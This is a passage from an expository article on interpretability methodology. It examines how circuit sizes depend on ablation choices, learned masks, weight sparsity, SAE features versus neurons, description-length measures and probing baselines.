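It is less clear that these circuits are equally good. On the name task, circuits of 3 to 12 edges in the same model disagreed with it on 69–82% of inputs, so they are better described as equally bad. When nearly disjoint circuits have almost identical errors, the measure may be insensitive to differences between circuits this small. The error of an empty circuit would help test this. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it, since some of it may come from limited data or approximation error. The repeated Edge Pruning runs are better evidence, because those circuits were clearly more faithful than guessing.

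A circuit may still have a stable core. Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits for one sentence in the name task. One was built from scores averaged over 1,000 sentences, one from the sentence itself, and five from its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Those edges are better supported than the other 434 in any one circuit, but all seven circuits came from the same attribution method and may share its errors.

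### How to interpret the distance

A reported circuit that is 2.65 times the size of the best known one is at least 2.65 times as large as necessary, and possibly more, because the best known circuit may itself contain surplus edges. A gap this large is a meaningful criticism of a method when both circuits meet the same faithfulness target on fresh data, with the same components and fill value. A small difference is harder to interpret because settings alone can change circuit size a lot. Equal sizes show only that the two searches did equally well, and a shared weakness may have kept both from finding a smaller circuit.

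The measured distance also depends on how hard people have searched. A circuit published today will look worse if someone finds a smaller one, even though neither the circuit nor the model has changed. A paper should therefore report which search produced its best known subset and how much computation that search used.

The size of the best known subset is an upper bound on how many components the model needs for the behaviour under the chosen ablation. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. So about one edge in 3,700 is enough to come within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy when all the other edges carry counterfactual activations.

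The size of the smallest possible circuit reflects what the model's parts can do, and it may understate how many of them normally take part. In the example with copies, the best subset has two components, but the intact model computes the 8 points twice and has three working parts. A search that rewards small size will always drop one of the copies. If the two routes were different, the search would keep whichever needed fewer components, even if the intact model relied mainly on the other.

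## Can a search find a circuit the model does not use?

In the example with copies, whichever copy a search keeps does the same job in the circuit as in the full model. But in a real network, ablating some components changes the inputs to the others, which can change what they compute. A search that tries enough combinations may therefore find a circuit that does the task by a method the intact model never uses.

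### Masks on random weights

Research on image classifiers showed early on how much the choice of components can achieve by itself. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) left a network's weights at their random starting values and learned only a mask over them. Some of the resulting subnetworks performed well, although nobody had trained a single weight. (The better-known lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that do well once researchers train them.)

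This can work, probably because a mask has so many subsets to choose from. Suppose a neuron adds up 20 random numbers between −1 and 1, and the task needs the total to be 0.5. A mask can select any of about a million subsets, and at least one will almost always add up to within 0.001 of 0.5. A mask with thousands of entries can fit far more complicated targets. So when a researcher learns a mask on a trained language model, a good score may come from what the model learned, the mask, or both.

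### Weight-sparse transformers

The question matters for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* because its main result depends on learned masks. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to trace.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. They mean-ablated the nodes the mask excluded and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

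Circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary model with few zero weights). Size is the number of edges, averaged over tasks, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The two models were trained separately and had similar pretraining loss. The same search found both sets of circuits, and the size ratio was about the same at every task loss tested.

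Counting edges favours the sparse model to some extent. A circuit of ten channels and ten neurons that read from them has 100 edges in a dense model, but 20 in a sparse model where each neuron reads from only two of the channels. The number of edges differs by a factor of 5, although both circuits have 20 nodes. One of the team acknowledges in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits when the model's own neurons and channels serve as features. Fewer connections do make a circuit easier to understand, which was the purpose of the project, but the number of nodes did not fall by a factor of 16.

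The search also had a lot of freedom. For each model and task, the researchers ran up to 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings, which improved the results dramatically. They then rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to improve its loss, though they were unsure this was principled. Learning the masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking by attribution did at every target loss.

There is good evidence that at least some of these circuits reflect the model's own computation. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. The researchers also used one circuit to predict a failure of the unpruned model. That circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

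However, the circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that resamples the nodes outside the circuit and requires values with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable. The researchers defended mean ablation partly by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than it helps. That argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search compares a huge number of circuits and keeps the ones that score well, so it may find the rare cases in which unusual states help.

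### A replication with a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this concern. Its author, a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on simple stories. Each model had two layers and 0.5 to 1.4 million nonzero parameters. The post measures circuits in nodes, so it can test whether sparse models have smaller circuits, but it cannot test the figure of 16.

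The size advantage mostly recurred. On two tasks that require choosing a pronoun, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

The author then made up a task that the model had no reason to learn. In the real task, "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, a male name calls for "is" and a female name for "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the nonsense answer with a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

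The author found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger. The search apparently benefits from what the model has learned, and a ten-node circuit is smaller than the one the search needed for an arbitrary behaviour. But if a circuit for a real task of this kind had 30 or more nodes, its size and loss alone would not show that the model uses it.

The model already distinguishes male from female names, so in the nonsense task the search may only have had to connect that distinction to two unusual outputs. The result therefore does not show that a mask can create any behaviour from nothing, though the experiments with random weights come closer to showing this. The comparison with 10 nodes is also imperfect. The full model probably gives "is" and "when" a much lower probability than a pronoun, and some of the extra nodes may be needed to raise the probability of those two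 words.

### How a circuit can differ from its model

Some individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuits than in the original models. One node in a pronoun circuit was positive when the first name in the sentence was female and negative when it was male. In the full model, the node's activation at the same position did not depend on that name. Another node identified questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

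Cancellation could produce such a change. Suppose two earlier components feed a node, and a female name makes one contribute +1 and the other −1, so the node's total is the same for both genders. If the search ablates the second component, the node becomes a gender detector. An explanation based on the circuit would then be correct for the pruned network but wrong for the original model.

A head's attention pattern can also differ between the circuit and the full model. In the full model, one head used by a pronoun circuit attended strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that compute this pattern, so its version of the head attended equally to every token. The head still worked because the nodes supplying the information it moved were active almost only on names. The circuit therefore left out how the model finds the name, an important part of the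 task.

A further experiment tested circuits on a type of input that the search had not used. In sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mainly match the first name.

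Of 100 searches with different random starting points and data orders, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, so they had adopted the second rule. Testing them on new sentences with opposite-gender names would not have revealed this. The full model is less accurate on same-gender sentences, so it may partly use the second rule, but a circuit that follows only that rule misrepresents the model.

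### Zero ablation and layer normalisation

The author used zero ablation for most of the work because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight, the author thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name then needed about 100 nodes. The 30-node circuit for the nonsense task was found with zero ablation, so it cannot serve as a control for a 100-node circuit found with mean ablation. One reply to the post reported that other experiments had generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation, so which method gives smaller circuits may depend on the models or tasks.

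The other choice concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. The divisor can be the stream's length in the circuit or its length in the full model. Suppose the stream has length 10 in the full model, and 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer. Their total of 5 becomes 0.5 after division by the length. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds 0.5 before normalisation. If pruning has also reduced the stream's length to 1, normalisation leaves the contribution at 0.5, and the circuit seems to contribute as much as all 50 nodes. With the full model's divisor of 10, the contribution would be 0.05.

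With the divisors frozen at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. Freezing also made the circuits generalise better to same-gender sentences in a model 3,072 dimensions wide, but worse in one 1,024 dimensions wide. The search settings were tuned only once for each model and task, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference. Freezing removes one way of producing a misleading circuit, but evidently not all of them.

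### Sparse models without learned masks

The post's author concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. Two other studies support judging the pruning method and weight-sparse training separately, because their evidence for sparse weights does not depend on learned masks.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines individual weights across the whole training distribution. A language model writes a short explanation of when a weight matters, and the method tests the explanation on held-out data. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformers were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense models.

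Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated weight matrices from ordinary trained models as products of two sparse matrices, and treated each dimension shared by the two as a unit. They ranked these units by attribution score on one set of examples and tested the resulting circuits on another. They compared methods only when the models with replaced weights had nearly equal losses before pruning. To reach the same targets, their circuits needed fewer edges and fewer units than circuits from rival decompositions. The saving in units is informative because it does not follow directly from counting nonzero weights. As a control, they split weight matrices exactly into products of two dense ones, and found that splitting alone did not account for the advantage.

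### Random and adversarial ablation

Ordinary pruning ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so the search can select a circuit that performs well because the effects of ablating different components cancel out. A reply to the LessWrong post suggested ablating only some of these components, chosen either at random or adversarially to maximize the loss.

The method comes from the work on splitting a model's weights into pieces. If a piece has an estimated importance g between 0 and 1 on a given token, the test multiplies it by

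mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength. Plain pruning sets r to 0 everywhere, which removes all the unimportant pieces together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws r at random instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that change the output most.

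In the earlier example, A, H and K contribute 4, 5 and −5, so the full model scores 4. A alone matches that score if H and K are both off. But an adversary can turn on H alone, which raises the score to 9, or K alone, which lowers it to −1. Only a circuit with all three components passes this test.

Random ablation also detects this problem, since the score would typically differ from 4 by about 2 points. However, it can miss the problem when many small contributions cancel. If fifty components of +0.1 and fifty of −0.1 replace H and K, random strengths mostly average out and the typical error falls to about 0.3. The adversary can still shift the score by 5 by turning on only the positive components.

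*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares plain and adversarial pruning on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

| How the search tested circuits | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

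The stricter test made the circuit 25 times larger. A search with random masks alone found a 14-piece circuit, which also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. In a second case, closing an angle bracket, adversarial pruning kept 158 pieces, compared with 14 for plain pruning.

The six-piece circuit is incomplete, but the model does use its pieces. They are almost exactly the most influential ones in the two main pathways of the larger circuit. Removing one of them from the full model changed the top prediction from "her" to "his". The six pieces also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". The circuit appears to capture part of the mechanism but leave out the pieces that suppress other predictions. The nonsense circuit is a more serious failure because the full model does not show the behaviour at all.

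Under plain masks, both circuits gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. The search rewarded a high probability for that word without requiring a match with the model, so this is unsurprising even in a more complete circuit.

The bracket task provides better evidence that adversarial ablation is the more realistic test. Removing the circuit's layer-1 attention output pieces at the relevant position from the full model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit left the probability at about 1 under plain masks, but under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

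A stronger adversary might require more than 150 pieces for the princess circuit, since the one in these tests took only four optimisation steps. On general text, the decomposed model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps and 40.2 after 320. But an adversary that is too strong can reject a good circuit by exploiting random noise in parts of the network that normally have no effect. The reply on LessWrong suggested making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of inputs, so that it cannot tailor them to each one. The paper does not settle how much robustness to demand, so a circuit size found this way depends on the strength of the adversary as well as on the fill value.

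### Three controls for a learned circuit

A nonsense task measures how small a circuit the search can produce for a behaviour the model does not have. The task should keep the real task's inputs and distinction but assign arbitrary outputs, and the search should use the same loss target, fill value and number of runs for both tasks. A researcher can then report the ratio of the two circuit sizes, which was about 3 in the LessWrong experiment. Several pairs of output words would give a better estimate than one, ideally with words to which the full model assigns about equal probability.

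Running the search on a model with random weights tests whether the search can find a circuit without anything the model learned. The LessWrong post cites the results on random image classifiers but does not include this control for its own circuits. For a weight-sparse model, shuffling the weights within each matrix would be more informative than drawing new dense weights, because shuffling keeps the number of connections the same. If circuits in shuffled sparse models also had far fewer edges than circuits in shuffled dense models at the same task loss, some of the 16-fold advantage would come from having sparse connections, not from how training arranged them.

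The third control tests the circuit on a type of input that the search never used, chosen so that plausible rules give different answers. For the pronoun task, these inputs were sentences with two names of the same gender. The circuit should reproduce the full model's answers, including its mistakes, as the bracket-counting circuit did when it predicted failures on long lists. Researchers can also compare each node's activations in the circuit and in the full model, which takes little computation and would have revealed the nodes that changed roles.

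A circuit can pass these controls and still describe the wrong mechanism, which is easiest to detect in a model whose mechanism is known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, on a toy model that computes a logical function in successive steps. The transcoder could reproduce the model's outputs by adding up separate one-step circuits, so its explanation left out the intermediate steps.

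## Are circuits of learned features smaller than circuits of neurons?

Researchers have to train another network to find SAE or transcoder features before they can build a circuit from them. One reason they do this is that feature circuits have looked far smaller than neuron circuits. Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features to recover most of a model's performance on a grammar task, but about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. Later work on larger models suggests that much of this gap came from the choice of which neurons to count.

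### Fewer than 100 features or 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the simplest kind, "The parents" should continue with "are", not "is". In another, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. They scored every SAE feature with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest. They varied the threshold to measure how faithfulness changes with circuit size, then did the same with neurons.

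The headline figures are averages over the four kinds of sentence. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuit that the researchers labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The ablation results also favoured features, since ablating a few feature nodes removed the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

A footnote defines "neuron" as any single coordinate of the model's activation vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. This is broader than the usual meaning, which covers only the units in the wide layer inside an MLP block, after the nonlinear function. A final matrix, the down projection, combines those units' activations into a shorter vector, which is the block's output. The comparison took its MLP "neurons" from this output rather than from the wide layer, and its other "neurons" included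 coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention layers' outputs.

Suppose one ordinary neuron carries the information that the subject is plural. The down projection multiplies its activation by 512 weights, one for each coordinate of the output. If the weights are about equal in size and later components read the whole pattern, each coordinate carries about 1/512 of the signal. A circuit can then keep the whole signal with one component before the projection, but needs about 256 components to keep half of it afterwards.

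The coordinates after the projection are also largely arbitrary. Rotating the axes of the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's predictions practically the same but change the number of coordinates in a circuit. The entries inside the MLP block generally can't be rotated this way without changing the predictions, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

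### What an error node contains

The feature count can understate a circuit's size, because Marks and colleagues let circuits include SAE error terms as nodes. A feature contributes one number times a fixed direction, but an error node is a whole vector. In Pythia-70M that vector has 512 entries, so three error nodes hold as many numbers as 1,536 neurons.

The researchers acknowledge that error nodes cannot be compared fairly with neurons, and they also plot results with the error nodes removed. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing only those in the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. A small feature circuit therefore either includes a few very large components, the error nodes, or runs inside a model damaged by their removal.

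An error node carries less information than 512 neurons, since the errors account for only a small part of the variance. But it is the part of the activation that nobody can interpret, so it weakens the claim that a short list of features explains the behaviour.

### Taking neurons from inside the MLP block

Arora and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same four kinds of sentence. They ranked components on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the top k, mean-ablated the rest and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. The SAEs came from a public collection and had eight features for every dimension of the vectors they reconstruct. The feature circuits could again include error nodes.

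They compared several units, of which three concern the MLP blocks.

| Unit | Number per layer | Number in the model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations (before the down projection) | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| MLP outputs (after it) | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| SAE features of the MLP outputs | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, although the model has 3.5 times as many activations as outputs. The attribution scores help explain why. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values, so the top few activations accounted for more of the total score. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model.

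With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method that needs only one backward pass. Circuits of about 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved the circuits built from SAE features of MLP outputs, and did not improve those built from features of the residual stream.

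The earlier gap therefore arose partly because integrated gradients ranked one kind of unit better than the other. A different ranking method, or a search, could change either count again.

The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs does not depend on having matched sentences. MLP activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives when the researchers used zero, instead of a counterfactual sentence, as the baseline for attribution. This was true under both mean and zero ablation.

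Results for two Gemma 2 models are similar but less decisive about features. In the 2-billion-parameter model, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. Arora and colleagues describe the neuron circuits in both this model and the 9-billion-parameter one as approaching or competitive with the SAE circuits. Enlarging the smaller model's SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to circuit size.

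The count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions. It covers only the MLP blocks, since the attention heads run normally while the researchers ablate the other neurons. The circuits in Pythia-70M included attention and residual-stream components, so the figures of 1,500 and 200 are not directly comparable. The tasks are short, templated sentences that test one point of grammar. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 200 neurons are still too many for a person to understand easily.

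### The neuron baseline in circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several layers. The largest version had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. With this replacement, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

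They compared it with a set of per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP block, and with the model's own neurons, setting every activation below some threshold to zero. At every threshold, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error, number of active units and automated measures of interpretability.

The researchers also built a graph for each prompt that shows how active features affect one another and the output. Their tables give figures for the two transcoders.

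| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors. The researchers plotted the same measures for neurons, using a threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of the smallest transcoders.

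Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, keeping the tracing method but replacing transcoder features with ordinary neurons. A threshold discards weakly active neurons even if the output depends on them. With all neurons present, the MLP blocks would compute exactly what they normally do, so the graph would have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1. Researchers could then prune the graph by influence, as they prune feature graphs, and see how quickly the score falls.

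Evidence from Ameisen and colleagues supports the objection. When they ablated features one at a time, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect on the model's output better than the feature's activation did. If the same holds for neurons, a threshold on activation is a poor way to choose them.

The threshold has a rationale, since the researchers found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations. Their comparison measures which units reproduce more of the model when all are about equally interpretable, not how many neurons a circuit needs. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected graphs of raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

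### Shorter paths and skipped steps

Short paths are easier to follow, but a transcoder can also shorten them by leaving out steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. This merging is useful if the later layers only amplify the same signal. However, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which Ameisen and colleagues point out is invisible in the cross-layer graph.

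The toy model at the end of the previous section shows how a sparsity penalty can encourage such omissions. The model takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, and its second layer checks whether both conditions hold. With a strong enough penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features, because its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model kept both steps.

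The penalty grows with the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.4. If two features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, the total is 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature also produces part of a later layer's output than when a second feature produces it, even if the model itself computes the answer in two steps.

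The toy-model paper also reports signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 small. Its cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The GPT-2 evidence is weaker because nobody knows that model's true steps, and the toy model itself has only 16 possible inputs. Still, these results mean that a path length of 2.3 may partly reflect the training penalty, so a smaller feature graph is not necessarily a better account of the model.

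### Why use features at all?

The case for features can rest on interpretability instead of size. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable individual units were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Among the 30 units with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause, features averaged 62.3 and neurons 30.2. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might give different scores. More importantly, these were again neurons in the broad sense, which includes arbitrary coordinates that nobody should expect to have a clear meaning.

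The automated scores from Ameisen and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they concern the MLP's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did find some neurons with clear roles, including one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. In a separate test on 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of one neuron could switch most of Llama's answers from the capital to the state. Other neurons are harder to summarise. One responds positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural forms in other languages.

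Features also did better in an experiment on removing a bias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, and a person judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession. They then removed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

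| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (ideally 50%) | Accuracy on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features that a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features with the largest effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons selected for their effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

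The researchers selected the units in the last two rows using labelled, balanced data, which the person in the second row did not have. The result shows that readable features can be useful. Without such data, nobody could have chosen the neurons, because almost none of them were interpretable.

The comparison of accuracies is less conclusive. The agreement experiment suggests that one feature has as much effect as many neurons, in which case removing 55 features is a larger intervention than removing 55 neurons. Removing several hundred neurons might have removed the bias as well as removing 55 features did. The neurons also included coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs, so the experiment does not show how MLP activations alone would have performed.

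On another task, features had no advantage. Mueller and colleagues tested whether methods could locate an intermediate quantity, such as which position in a multiple-choice list holds the right answer. They selected dimensions of the residual stream, replaced their values with those from another question, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it would if those dimensions held the quantity. Averaged over layers, selecting raw dimensions gave the predicted answer 63% of the time in Gemma 2 and 69% in Llama 3.1, while selecting SAE features gave it 54% and 55% of the time.

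For the carried digit in two-digit addition, raw dimensions of the residual stream scored 33% in Gemma and 47% in Llama, while features scored 32% and 38%. The raw dimensions did at least as well even though they are the kind of "neuron" that should be at a disadvantage. The score depends on accuracy, not on how few units are selected, so features could still give shorter lists.

### Counting nodes, edges or bits

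Even with the neurons and the task fixed, a circuit's size depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. The default pruning method used by Ameisen and colleagues typically reduces the number of nodes in a graph by a factor of 10 and the number of edges in the same graph by a factor of 500.

Arora and colleagues also searched for edges between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Two hundred neurons have at most 19,900 pairs, so keeping 200 good neurons and every edge between them might take fewer edges. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different ablation and attribution methods, but it suggests that the edge count reflects the difficulty of ranking edges as well as the number the task requires.

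Grouping changes the count again. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. A reader has to keep only the six groups in mind, but the circuit that the method found has 257 neurons. Ameisen and colleagues likewise merge related features into "supernodes" by hand before drawing a simplified graph.

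As a formula, the rule that Mueller and colleagues use to compare whole blocks with single neurons is

size = sum, over edges u → v in the circuit, of the share of u's neurons that the circuit includes

If a block has 4,096 output coordinates and 100 outgoing edges, including the whole block adds 100 to the size, while including 41 coordinates, about 1% of them, adds about 1. This rule works reasonably well for parts of a fixed vector, but it would give odd results for learned features. In Llama, a feature would count as 1/32,768 of a block and an MLP neuron as 1/14,336, so 200 features would count as less than half as much as 200 neurons. Doubling the dictionary size would halve the measured size of a 200-feature circuit, even though it would still contain 200 features.

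Counting bits avoids this problem. The number of ways to choose k components from N is C(N, k), so a list that identifies one such choice takes

bits = log₂ C(N, k)

Naming 200 of Llama's 458,752 neurons takes about 2,516 bits, while naming 200 of its 1,048,576 features takes about 2,755 because there are more to choose from. A feature circuit would need to have about 181 features to take as few bits as 200 neurons. Specifying which of five token positions each component matters at adds about 464 bits to either list of 200.

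In Pythia-70M, three vectors in each of six layers give 9,216 coordinates and 589,824 features. If we ignore token positions, the same calculation gives about 5,900 bits to name 1,500 of the coordinates and about 1,390 to name 100 of the features. The feature circuit is 15 times smaller by number of nodes but only about 4 times smaller in bits. Neither figure includes the contents of the error nodes.

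The dictionary also adds to the size of a feature circuit's description. Anyone who has the model already has its neurons, but a feature is meaningless without the direction it stands for. In Llama, each direction consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the directions for 200 features take about 13 million bits, nearly 5,000 times as many as the list itself.

One dictionary can serve many circuits, so the bits needed to describe it can be divided among them. In Pythia-70M, the full set of directions takes about 4.8 billion bits at the same precision. If features save 4,500 bits per circuit, the savings match the size of the dictionary after about a million circuits. If feature and neuron circuits have the same number of components, as in Llama, the savings never match it. Researchers don't train SAEs to save bits on lists of components, but the calculation shows how much a simple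 count of nodes leaves out.

### Description length for SAEs

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this kind of accounting to the SAE itself. It treats an SAE as a way to send a model's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the strengths of the active features and the decoder, the part of the SAE that turns those strengths back into activations. The description length is the total number of bits. For a tolerance ε, the minimal description length is

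MDL_ε(x) = the smallest description length of any SAE with Loss(x, x̂) < ε

Here x is the original activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The loss can measure the reconstruction error or how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions. The tolerance serves the same purpose as the faithfulness target for a circuit.

A lower L0 does not guarantee a shorter description under this measure. Suppose a sender uses 8 bits for each feature's strength and compares two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well.

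| Features in the dictionary | Active on a token (L0) | Bits to name them | Bits for their strengths | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 50 | 536 | 400 | 936 |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 641 | 320 | 961 |

The larger dictionary uses a fifth fewer features per token but needs more bits, even before counting its decoder, which is 32 times the size. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every activation the model produces. Its L0 would be 1, but it would explain nothing, and its decoder would be as long as the data.

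Description length also clarifies when thresholded neurons are a fair baseline. Instead of 50 features, a sender could use the 936 bits in the first row to transmit the values of about 53 of the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's MLP blocks, without needing a dictionary. We can then compare how well the 53 neurons and the 50 features reproduce the block's output. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 18-layer model, and the neurons did much worse. So features can describe a model's activity on arbitrary text with far fewer active units than neurons can, even if a circuit for one particular task needs no more neurons than features.

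## How do baselines change what a probe is said to find?

SAE features might also help researchers read information out of a model. If a feature responds to past-tense verbs, a probe that reads only that feature should detect the past tense. To test whether features help, researchers compare probes on features with ordinary probes. As with probing before SAEs, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what else could have achieved it.

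Suppose a probe on a model's activations tags each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and gets 97% right. Giving each word its most common tag in the training data gets about 90% right without any neural network. The probe itself also learns during training. If the activations preserve which word the model has just read, a large probe with enough examples can memorise each word's tag. Its accuracy will then be high even if the model has learned no grammar.

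### Probing an untrained network

One remedy is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* with LSTMs, a type of network that was common before transformers. They trained some on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, and left others untrained. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted either one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe a word's grammatical role in more detail.

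| Task | Share of probe training data | Best trained network | Untrained network | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 94.8% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

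When the probe was trained on all its data, the trained network scored only 3.2 points higher than the untrained one on parts of speech. When the probe was trained on 1% of the data, the gap was 15.3 points, and the untrained network scored below the simple word-by-word rule.

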